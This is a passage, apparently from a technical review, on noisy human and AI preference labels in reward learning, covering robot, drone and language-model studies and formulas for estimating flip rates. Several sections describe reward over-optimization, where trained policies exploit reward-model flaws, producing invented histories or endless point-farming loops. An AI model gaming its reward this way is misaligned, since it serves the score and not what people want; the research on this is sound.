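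Regret predicted the labels better than summed reward did. Its average loss on held-out labels was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for always predicting an even split. A forecaster who always gives the predicted choice a 69% chance, and is right 69% of the time, has a loss of 0.62, while one who does the same at 74% has a loss of 0.57. Regret therefore still leaves much of people's behaviour unpredicted.

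A second test didn't depend on the exact formula. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. The correlations were at least 0.3, too large to be chance with this many labels.

The researchers also learned reward functions from random subsets of the labels and computed the best behaviour under each function. With about 180 labels or more, both rules always led to nearly optimal driving, although the regret rule usually did slightly better. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret rule succeeded more often. In this game, assuming the wrong rule mainly increased the number of labels the learner needed.

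That result makes summed reward look better than it should, because the researchers had collected a second batch of labels solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward agents did worse than a van moving at random.

Regret has its own weakness with novices, because it assumes that people can recognize good behaviour when they see it. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was usually hard to work out, and they acknowledge that the assumption is less realistic where people lack expertise. A novice watching a robot arm may judge it against a mistaken idea of the best movement. Some of their consistent choices would then look like errors when regret is computed from optimal behaviour.

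### What the learner makes of these labels

A reward model that assumes summed reward can still fit regret-based labels, because regret is also summed over moves. In the example above, each of the three moves in clip A has a regret of 0, while those in clip B have regrets of 1, 0 and 1. If a flexible network scores each move as minus its regret, the total scores exactly predict the choices of someone who judges by regret, even when those choices contradict the oracle.

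An agent trained on those scores would drive to the destination, because only wasted moves lose points. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the network could add 1 to every score and fit the comparisons just as well. Useful moves would then earn 1 and wasted moves 0. Driving straight to the destination would earn 5 and end the episode, while driving back and forth would earn 1 on every second move indefinitely. The fruitless loops in the 2018 Atari experiments may have had a similar cause.

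A learner that assumes people judge by regret avoids this problem, because adding a constant to the reward changes which route is best and so changes the choices the learner predicts. The constant is also harmless when every episode has the same length, as in the 1,000-step walking tasks. People who judge those tasks by regret could disagree with the oracle often and still train a good agent.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best behaviour, and that comparisons based on summed reward sometimes don't. One of its counterexamples shows that errors can be useful. An agent can either get nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of winning W and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if W is more than 10. A person who compares summed rewards without error prefers winning to nothing and nothing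 to losing whether W is 9 or 11, so their preferences can't show whether the agent should gamble.

If a judge makes more errors on closer pairs, the frequencies of their choices show whether the win outweighs the loss. With a rationality constant of 0.1, such a judge prefers getting nothing to taking the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to getting nothing 71% of the time if W is 9, and 75% of the time if W is 11. An oracle's perfect labels can therefore contain less information about the size of rewards than a fallible judge's labels.

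### Changing the rule people use

Instead of fitting the model to people, researchers can try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They taught all participants the true reward and changed only how people used it to choose between clips. They tested three methods:

- **Showing quantities.** The screen displayed each clip's summed reward or its regret. Nobody told participants to use these numbers.
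- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the quantity for one of the rules, then practised choosing by it with feedback. In a follow-up, they learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards.
- **Rewording the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage summed reward. The other asked which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage regret.

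The table shows how often people's labels matched the choices of an error-free judge using a given rule. Each cell compares a control group with a group the researchers tried to influence towards that rule.

| Method | People per group | Match with summed reward: control / influenced | Match with regret: control / influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% / 75.3% | 55.9% / 75.8% |
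| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% / 75.5% | 68.8% / 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% / 86.3% | 72.9% / 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% / 65.2% | 69.9% / 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had large effects for both rules, but it requires knowing the true reward, which would make reward learning unnecessary. Training is more practical. It raised the match between people's judgments and summed reward by 22 percentage points in the same game and 26 in the new one. For regret, it added 7 points in the same game and nothing in the new one. People found regret harder to calculate in the new game and had more trouble concentrating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this is why the training did not carry over. The control group also matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

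Rewording the question moved people about 10 points towards summed reward and had no clear effect on regret. The researchers also tried rewording in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Regret in this version depends on the decision to enter a tunnel, not on where the van comes out. A third rule includes the outcome by adding the reward collected to the change in the van's prospects. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" raised the match with this third rule from 67.8% to 69.4%. Asking about better decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Neither change was statistically significant.

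People seem to find regret a more natural rule than summed reward. After training in the delivery game, they rated their agreement with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for summed reward.

Labels that fit a rule better usually produced better agents. In one exception, training people to use summed reward in the delivery game made their labels much more predictable, yet the resulting agents did worse than those trained on the control group's labels. The researchers think this happened because comparisons of summed reward cannot determine the reward's level.

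Nine or ten people supplied all the labels in each group of the smaller experiments, so the results are less certain than the hundreds of labels suggest. The researchers also removed 33 of 60 people from the rewording experiment for inattention or poor understanding of the game. In the same-game training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 from each of the control and summed-reward groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Some of the differences between groups may reflect who remained after these removals.

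### One person's labels for acrobatic flight

The delivery game has a few simple rewards that people can learn. A reward is harder to write for an aerobatic manoeuvre, where style matters. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops, called powerloops, using either simulated labels or labels from one person.

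The simulated labels came from a reward that the researchers had written by hand:

reward = 0.5 · speed around the loop − 3 · distance from the loop's plane − small penalties for jerky commands.

They also changed how the reward model handles uncertainty. For each clip, it predicts a mean reward m and a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring A to B is

Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

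where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 92%. If both standard deviations are 3, it falls to 68%, so a label that contradicts the prediction has less effect on training. The method, called REC, averages five such models. It also adds a random bonus to the reward where the models disagree, to encourage exploration.

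| Training signal | Reward earned, mean and standard deviation of three runs |
|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | 432 ± 191 |
| 1,000 simulated labels, PrefPPO | 239 ± 157 |
| 1,000 simulated labels, REC | 382 ± 81 |
| 1,000 human labels, REC | Not scored |

With simulated labels, REC earned 88% of what the handwritten reward achieved. For the version with human labels, the person compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips, and the software discarded the 64 they couldn't judge. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Leaving out ties, the person's choices agreed with the handwritten reward only 60.7% of the time. Yet the agent learned the powerloop, and the researchers flew it on a real 220-gram drone.

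As with the students' backflip labels, random mistakes probably do not explain most of the disagreement. If 39.3% of the labels were reversed at random, 1,000 labels would carry only as much information as about 33 correct ones, which is very little for teaching a manoeuvre at which many agents got stuck after the first half-flip. The person may instead have judged by a different but workable standard.

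Such a difference could arise when the reward formula penalises something the person can barely see. If the formula measures distance in metres and speed in metres per second, drifting half a metre out of the loop's plane lowers the reward as much as 3 metres per second of speed raises it. A camera facing the loop would barely show that drift, so the person might ignore it without having any opinion about how much it should count. Merk and colleagues warn that the camera angle affects how good a manoeuvre looks.

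The drone trained on human labels and the one trained on simulated labels both flew powerloops, in simulation and in reality, but the study can't establish which flew better. The person chose which saved version of the human-trained agent to fly, whereas the researchers chose the simulated-label version by its reward. The successful flight shows only that the human labels were good enough to teach the maneuver, though Merk and colleagues argue that the low agreement highlights that preference-based methods are better at capturing what people want. A better test would be to have people compare the flights without knowing which labels had trained each drone.

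The researchers also used 1,000 human labels to teach the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight. They had not written a reward for this task, so they could not calculate an agreement rate.

### When people can see the totals

The drone study doesn't show whether the person would have followed the handwritten reward if they had known each clip's total. The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* saw the totals, and in some ambiguous comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower total.

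People probably made these choices deliberately. If five people each slip 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the recorded reasons were clumsy or indirect movements. The task was to open a window with a robot arm. Its true reward depends on how close the arm is to the handle and how far the window has moved, but not on whether the movement is smooth or direct. However, the paper presents these comparisons as examples, so they don't show how often people overrule the reward.

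The paper's method starts from a rough reward, such as the distance from the arm to the object, and uses preference labels to learn a correction. On a door-unlocking task, it reached a 100% success rate even when the starting reward had the wrong sign. It also performed well with a simulated teacher that erred mostly on close pairs. But when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers at random, the method did only slightly better than PEBBLE, which has no starting reward.

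### Ratings instead of comparisons

People can also disagree with a model because the form of the feedback doesn't suit them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, a method in which people rate one clip at a time as, for example, bad, neutral or good. They can rate two clips as both bad, which they couldn't express by choosing between them.

In each training step, R4 draws one clip from every rating class and ranks the clips by their predicted reward. The ranking is smooth, so small changes in the predictions change the ranks. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. If a person rated three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Training then raises the predicted reward of the first clip relative to the third.

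An earlier rating method gives each rating class a fixed band of predicted reward and pushes every clip in the class towards the middle of its band. This penalizes real differences between two "good" clips. R4 requires only that clips with higher ratings have higher predicted rewards. If one person rates a slow walk "good" and a stricter person rates it "neutral", both can still rank the clips correctly, provided that R4 learns from each person's ratings separately.

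R4 outperformed the earlier method when real people gave the ratings, although participants varied substantially. It also matched or outperformed the earlier method with simulated ratings, so its advantage isn't specific to human judgment.

In this study of eight participants and two robot tasks, the small gap between human and simulated ratings is encouraging for using simulated teachers, but it doesn't establish that people rated almost without error. R4's theoretical guarantees assume error-free ratings, but a method can work in practice even when its assumptions fail. When participants vary this much, the gap can also be large for some of them even if the average gap is small.

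### How much apparent noise comes from the wrong rule

The control groups in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow a rough estimate, because these people knew the true reward and nobody tried to influence how they judged. The table shows how many of their labels contradicted each rule.

| Control group | Contradicted summed reward | Contradicted regret | Share of apparent errors removed by using regret |
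|---|---|---|---|
| Showing quantities | 51.4% | 44.1% | 14% |
| Training, same game | 46.3% | 31.2% | 33% |
| Training, new game | 40.0% | 27.1% | 32% |
| Rewording the question | 45.2% | 30.1% | 33% |

In three of the four groups, judging the labels by regret instead of summed reward removes about a third of the apparent errors. In the first group, which is the largest, it removes only a seventh. That group's clips usually started from different places, which makes it harder to compare how well the van drove, and the question asked which clip showed "better behavior". Ties add uncertainty to all four estimates, because two clips' summed rewards over three moves are often equal, and an error-free judge of summed reward has no preference between such clips even when people do.

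The wrong rule is therefore a substantial cause of apparent noise in this game, but most of the contradictions remain. Some may come from people who misjudged the best route, and others from people who used a standard that neither rule describes.

Slips probably account for some of the rest. The people trained to use summed reward were asked which path had the highest score so far, which has a correct answer. Even so, 24.5% of their labels in the delivery game and 13.7% in the space game did not match the rule. A different idea of good driving can't explain a wrong answer to that question unless people ignored it. Some of the mismatches may be due to ties rather than slips. All ten people in the delivery game had earned the same score on their last six practice pairs, which suggests that they understood the rule.

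Judging by regret also doesn't explain failed retests, since someone who always judged by regret would choose the same clip three days later, as would someone who always added up rewards. People might switch between rules, and the rewording experiment shows that a few words can shift some of their choices. But neither rule explains why someone would switch when the question stays the same.

The distinction between regret and summed reward hardly matters for most chatbot labels, including those in the three-day retest. A whole response usually counts as a single action, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the value at the start is the same for both. If nothing follows the response, the two rules then give the same ranking.

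Showing people the same pairs from the delivery game again could help explain the remaining choices that contradict regret. Within each of the smaller groups, almost every pair had only one judge, who saw it once, so researchers can't tell from the existing labels which choices were stable and which were accidental. Slips or unsettled preferences would be the more likely cause if people reversed many of the choices that contradict regret. If they repeated most of them, researchers would need a better description of how people judge.

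## Language models: simulated annotators that needed added noise

Because chat has no programmed reward, researchers who want simulated labels usually show two responses to another language model and ask which is better. Robotics researchers worried that simulated teachers made too few mistakes to be realistic, but they seldom had human results to check this against. Researchers working on language models did have such results. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that labels from a single consistent model were a misleading guide to what happens when a model is trained on people's labels, and they had to add noise to the simulated labels to correct this.

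### Building a noisy crowd

AlpacaFarm is a simulator that lets researchers test training methods cheaply before paying people for labels. Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small language model, to imitate 10,000 example responses. This starting model then wrote two responses to each of 10,000 other instructions, and both crowd workers and simulated annotators compared each pair.

The simulated crowd had 13 members, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, all OpenAI models of the time. The prompts differed in their layout, their examples and the number of comparisons they contained. Two included instructions for GPT-4 to favour long or short responses. The software shuffled the order of the responses in each pair because the models tended to choose whichever came first.

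For training, the software also replaced half of all answers with coin tosses. Since a coin toss is right half the time, this reversed 25% of the labels. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues had assumed that 10% of people's answers were random. Coin tosses cost nothing, so 1,000 labels cost $6, compared with $300 for labels from people.

Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowd workers on 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one whose agreement with GPT-4 was about 50%.

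The researchers compared each annotator with the majority vote of three people. The simulated crowd, without flips, matched the majority 65% of the time, a person outside the three matched it 66% of the time, and a single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. The person's 34% disagreement is not an error rate, since the majority can also be wrong. Replacing half of the simulated crowd's answers with coin tosses should lower its rate to about 57.5%. By this measure, the flips only made the simulated crowd a worse substitute for a person, and the single GPT-4 prompt would have been the best one.

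### When the score rises and the quality falls

The case for the flips came from over-optimization during training. When a language model learns from a reward model, the reward model's score can keep rising while people's opinion of the responses falls.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 500 is a long list of invented facts that the reward model badly overrates. A batch of 4 has a less than 1% chance of containing such a response, so the highest score usually goes to a good response. A batch of 1,024 has an 87% chance of containing at least one, which will probably get the highest score.

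Reinforcement learning can find the same flaws gradually. The starting model answered the question "Who made Berlin?" by crediting the German people. After training on the noisy simulated labels, it wrote a long, detailed and largely false history that included a Roman city named "Berlinium".

Dubois and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates) and expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its own highest-scoring responses. They measured each model's win rate, the share of instructions on which a judge preferred its response to Davinci003's. With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, win rates rose at first and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. With consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates didn't fall. A developer who relied on that prompt would have concluded that best-of-1,024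 was much better than PPO, but people preferred PPO's responses.

The researchers suspected that variable labels made the reward model less accurate. They measured variability as how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source. They also used best-of-n sampling to test the effects of label flips and annotator variety separately.

| Source of labels | Variability | Over-optimization |
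|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes, the strongest among simulated labels |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flips | Not reported | Apparently, but weaker |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 0.10 | No |

Flips therefore mattered more than variety. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimization, rather than deriving a rate from human errors. The simulator's reproduction of this effect is therefore not independent evidence that people make random mistakes at that rate.

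Random variability is probably not the whole reason that human labels led to over-optimization. If all pairs are equally hard, the simulated crowd's variability of 0.26 without flips implies 0.43 with 25% flips, which is what the researchers measured. The same calculation gives 0.39 for 17.5% flips. At that rate the simulated crowd would already have been more variable than people, yet its labels didn't lead to over-optimization. People may also have shared tastes that a reward model can exaggerate. They preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time, although the simulated annotators had similar tastes (64% and 63%).

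Label noise isn't necessary for over-optimization either. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found over-optimization with error-free labels, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) extended their experiment. In this design, a large reward model serves as the true standard, and much smaller reward models learn from its labels. AlpacaFarm's consistent judge might also have led to over-optimization if the search had gone further.

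Coste and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong and tested whether an ensemble of five reward models was harder to exploit than a single model. Suppose the five models score one response at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and another at 3.5 each. The first has the higher average, 4, because of a single outlier. Ranking responses by their lowest score picks the second. With best-of-n sampling and noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimization. Using the lowest score prevented it, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models. Ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

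### Did the rankings carry over?

A simulator can be useful without closely resembling people if it ranks methods in the same order as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared win rates from a fully simulated process with those from one in which people supplied the labels and judged the results. The rank correlation across 11 systems was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

Most of these systems, which ranged from GPT-4 to the base LLaMA 7B model, were easy to rank. Some were existing models that had not been trained on either set of labels. Among the six that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

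| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 example responses | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 example responses (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Only four of the six methods learned from preferences. Their order was the same in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two other methods did poorly in simulation, so the researchers never tested them with people and would have missed a method that works only with human labels. The simulator was also a poor guide to at least one setting, since the best penalty for drifting from the starting model was ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones.

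Labels that are useful for testing methods can still produce a poor model. When people judged the results, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels had a win rate of 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO reached 50% when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% when trained on human labels. The 55% may be inflated because the same small pool of crowd workers supplied the labels and judged the results.

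### How much noise can a language model take?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, 2024) measured the harm from flipping labels at many different rates. They trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarize posts and answer questions, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the labels without training a separate reward model. An existing reward model about 14 times as large supplied the labels and scored the results.

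Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still beat the starting model with 45% wrong labels, but fell behind it at 50%.

The damage accelerates because equal increases in the flip rate remove a growing share of the surplus of correct labels over wrong ones. At a flip rate of epsilon, that surplus is 1 − 2 · epsilon of all labels. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels reduces it from 80% to 60%, a loss of a quarter. Going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 20% to zero.

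Errors on close pairs did about as much harm as the same number of random flips, unlike in Li and colleagues' robot tasks. But none of the errors consistently favoured a feature such as length, so the experiment doesn't show how a shared human bias would affect training. Stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model generally didn't reduce the damage. Discarding low-confidence labels helped with some types of noise.

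In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) tested newer methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a public dataset after swapping 5% to 30% of its labels. A separate reward model then compared each trained model with one trained by plain DPO on the original labels. The table shows win rates on 80 test questions.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
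|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| γ-PO | 52% | 49% | 44% | 31% |
| Dr.DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| RE-PO | 47% | 48% | 41% | 39% |
| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

Four of the six methods lost clearly at 30% flips, even though they are designed to resist noise. Smaller differences mean little, because with 80 questions a win rate can be off by about 11 points by chance, and each figure comes from a single run. The table has no row for plain DPO. In a separate test with a larger model, PLC-DPO roughly tied with plain DPO on two datasets with clean labels, but won 72% and 70% of comparisons when both were trained on data with 30% flips. The flips must therefore have harmed plain DPO more, though the comparison doesn't show by how much.

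The losses look larger than those in the 2024 experiment, possibly because the labels treated as clean already contained errors. Of the dataset's original labels, 22.9% conflicted with the scores of the reward model used to judge the results. If the scores were right every time, flipping 30% of the labels at random would bring the share of wrong labels to about 39%, close to the level at which Gao and colleagues found steep losses.

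PLC-DPO works somewhat like RIME, the filter for robot tasks. It checks each label against the preferences the language model has learned so far, then mostly keeps the label, reverses it or treats the pair as a tie. With 20% random flips, a flipped pair looked more suspicious than an intact one 73% of the time. When the flips were on hard pairs and affected 5% of the data, this figure was 29%, which is worse than guessing.

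Results also conflict in tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers and preference labels are not needed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when 20% to 30% of annotations were wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most combinations of model and subject did almost as well with up to 30% wrong rewards as with none. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong rewards in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems, so no single flip rate is safe for every model and task.

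### Why accuracy can survive noise that harms the trained model

Reward models often appear more robust to label noise than the language models trained with them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. They conclude that accuracy, the share of test pairs a reward model ranks correctly, is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped.

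With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, so calling them "unaffected" is generous. If the peak was 70%, keeping 90% of it means an accuracy of 63%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model would have lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

The reward models' confidence fell much further, with their predicted probabilities clustering around 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model should learn this from such labels, because random errors shrink the gap in predicted reward even when most labels still favor the better response, A. The table shows the calculation for 30% flips. Its last two rows include an assumed random error in the reward model's estimate of the gap, with a standard deviation of 0.5 both with and without flips.

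| | Obvious pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for A, no flips | 95% | 60% |
| Labels for A, 30% flips | 68% | 54% |
| Reward gap, no flips | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Reward gap, 30% flips | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Correct ranking, no flips | Almost 100% | 79% |
| Correct ranking, 30% flips | 93% | 63% |

Accuracy would hardly change on a test of mostly obvious pairs. But a language model in training increasingly has to choose among its own good responses. These are close pairs, on which the reward model has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The same pattern appears in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, where random label noise hurt accuracy more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions.

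Lower confidence can be an improvement. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels in one dataset offset some of the reward model's overconfidence, reducing the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities from 0.183 to 0.086.

The size of the gaps nevertheless matters for training, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the responses a language model is likely to write for one prompt. The time that training needs to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to

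(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If noise makes every gap four times smaller, the variance falls by a factor of 16 and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 2.5. Training can therefore be slower with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly than with a less accurate one that has larger gaps. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this result.

Developers can multiply all the scores to restore their original spread, as Razin and colleagues did. But this enlarges the reward model's random errors along with the real differences, so it can't recover information that the flips removed.

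Accuracy tests also use stored responses, whereas a language model in training writes new ones and shifts towards those that score highest. A rare overrated response hardly affects average accuracy, but a best-of-1,024 search can select it. Pan and colleagues add that reward models tend to memorize the patterns in wrong labels, which the language model can then exploit.

### Human and AI labels on newer models

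Randomly flipping some of an AI judge's labels makes them less consistent, but it doesn't correct a preference that people don't share. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls AI labels biased whenever the AI's probability of preferring a response differs from people's. If 60% of people prefer A and an AI judge picks it 95% of the time, its labels are biased even though it agrees with the majority. Random flips could lower the 95% to 60%. But if the AI picks B 95% of the time, flipping labels at random with a probability below 50% can't make A the majority choice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that language models' judgments show less disagreement than people's do.

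Biased labels can still train good models. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison of models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels. People had no significant preference between the two for summaries or helpful dialogue, and they rated the models trained on AI labels as more harmless.

In a more recent comparison, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, or on both. The votes came from Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where several of the researchers work. The human votes alone gave a lower loss on test data than the AI labels alone, though there were fewer than half as many of them. Simply combining the two was better than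 using AI labels alone but no better than using human votes alone.

The loss may exaggerate the difference in quality, because it penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong rankings. If 70% of people prefer A, a reward model that predicts 70% has an average loss of 0.61. One that has learned from a very consistent judge might predict 95%, for a loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing 50%, even though both models rank A first. The researchers' expert test set also consists of Arena votes, so it favours labels from Arena's users, much as scoring by the true reward favours an oracle.

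Driss and colleagues improved the combined data by learning a weight for each label. They used a small set of trusted comparisons to estimate whether giving a label more weight would improve the reward model's predictions, and adjusted the weights accordingly. With these weights, AI labels alone came much closer to human votes, and the combination did better than either source. They didn't train a language model on the resulting rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage of human votes would carry over to a chatbot's responses.

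## How large is the noise? From performance gaps and agreement rates to error rates

Researchers cannot count wrong preference labels directly because they have no record of what each person would have chosen without making a mistake. They can estimate the share of flipped labels from how often people agree, how many more labels training needs from people than from an oracle, or how often a reward model's predictions differ from people's labels. Each estimate relies on assumptions that real data violate.

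### Agreement between two answers

Suppose two judges compare the same pair of responses, one of which is better, and each picks the wrong one with probability e, the flip rate. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability (1 − e)² and both are wrong with probability e². They agree in either case, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − e)² + e².

It follows that 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)², and therefore

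e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared people's labels with their own labels from a different day and found an agreement rate A of 0.68. This gives 1 − 2e = √(2A − 1) = 0.6, so the flip rate e is 20%. The 95% interval for the agreement rate, 57% to 77%, corresponds to flip rates between 13% and 31%. The same calculation gives a flip rate of 15% for "much better" labels and 29% for "slightly better" labels.

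Ties could halve the main estimate of the error rate, e. If 13 of the 24 mismatches were switches to "about the same" rather than reversals, excluding them would leave 51 agreements in 62 cases, or 82%, and e would fall to about 10%.

Other studies of language models give figures in between. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed 76% of the time about summaries and 73% about responses to general instructions. By the same formula, these rates imply flip rates of 14% and 16%.

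AlpacaFarm's crowd workers need a different formula, because Dubois and colleagues compared each person with the majority of three others. A majority of three is wrong if two or all three of its members are wrong, which happens with probability

m = 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

The person and the majority agree if both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)(1 − m) + e · m.

The observed agreement was 66%, which requires an error rate e of about 0.26. At that rate, the majority is wrong 17% of the time. The table gives the flip rates for other levels of agreement.

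| Agreement | Flip rate, two judges | Flip rate, one judge and a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 8% |
| 80% | 11% | 16% |
| 70% | 18% | 23% |
| 60% | 28% | 31% |

### Shared biases and different tastes

Errors that annotators share make the estimate too low. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that a text's assertiveness skews how many factual errors people perceive in it. If confident wording misleads most annotators in the same way, they agree with one another, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

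For example, suppose judges slip on 10% of all pairs, and on a tenth of the pairs the wording makes the worse response look better to everyone, so a judge chooses correctly only by slipping. Two judges agree 82% of the time on both kinds of pair, so the formula gives a flip rate of 10%. The true rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. Retesting the same people doesn't help, because whatever misled them the first time will probably mislead them again. They may also remember their first answer, which would raise agreement further.

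Differences in taste have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. If annotators never made mistakes but were evenly divided on 68% of the pairs and unanimous on the rest, one person would match the majority of three others 66% of the time, exactly as in AlpacaFarm. The formula would then give a flip rate of 26% instead of zero. A retest avoids this error because a person with an unusual but settled taste makes the same choice again.

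The gap between the retest's 20% and AlpacaFarm's 26% can't reliably be attributed to taste. The people, questions and answer options all differed, and the retest's interval alone is three times as wide as the gap.

The formula also ignores differences in difficulty between pairs. People who always choose correctly on 36% of pairs and guess at random on the other 64% would agree with themselves 68% of the time, as in the retest. Their average error rate would be 32%, rather than the 20% the formula gives. This is the highest average compatible with that agreement rate if nobody does worse than chance on any pair. The extra errors would matter little if people guess because the two responses are almost equally good, but a great deal if they guess because recognizing the better one takes expertise.

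Cleaning a dataset can distort the estimated error rate more than any of these factors. In the HelpSteer3 data that Khorasani and colleagues audited, three votes were split on 4.8% of the pairs. Three independent judges with error rate e split with probability 3e(1 − e), so e would be only 1.6%. But the dataset's creators had already removed contradictory pairs, so this estimate leaves them out.

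The formula has no solution when agreement is below 50%, because two answers with independent errors at the same rate agree at least half the time. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the scores given to two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI annotators. Random slips can't explain agreement of only 40%. Ties may be part of the reason, because a person can give two responses the same score and still rank one above the other. Scoring may also lead people to attend to different qualities than ranking does.

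### How many labels people need to match an oracle

Flips make each label less informative, so a judge who makes them needs more labels to train an equally good agent. Suppose a judge would choose A with the Bradley-Terry probability P, and a flip then reverses the answer with probability e. The recorded label favours A with probability

q = e + (1 − 2e) · P.

Training uses the label to estimate the reward gap between the two clips. The standard measure of how much the label reveals about that gap is its Fisher information, which is the squared rate at which q changes with the gap, divided by the label's variance, q(1 − q). Flips slow the rate of change by a factor of 1 − 2e. Compared with a label that is never flipped, the label therefore keeps this fraction of its information:

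(1 − 2e)² · P(1 − P) / (q(1 − q)).

In a close comparison, P and q are both one half, and the fraction of information that survives is (1 − 2e)². When one option is clearly better, P(1 − P) is nearly zero but flips keep q(1 − q) well above it, so the fraction is much smaller.

Christiano and colleagues reported that human labels on Atari often did about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels, and that on the robot tasks they were between half as efficient and equally efficient. If flips alone explain this and all comparisons are close, then (1 − 2e)² is 0.6 for Atari, which gives an e of 0.11. Half efficiency on the robots gives 0.15. These are upper limits, because on easier pairs fewer flips do the same damage:

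| Chance of choosing A before any flip | Information left with 10% flips | Flip rate that explains 40% fewer labels | Flip rate that explains half efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
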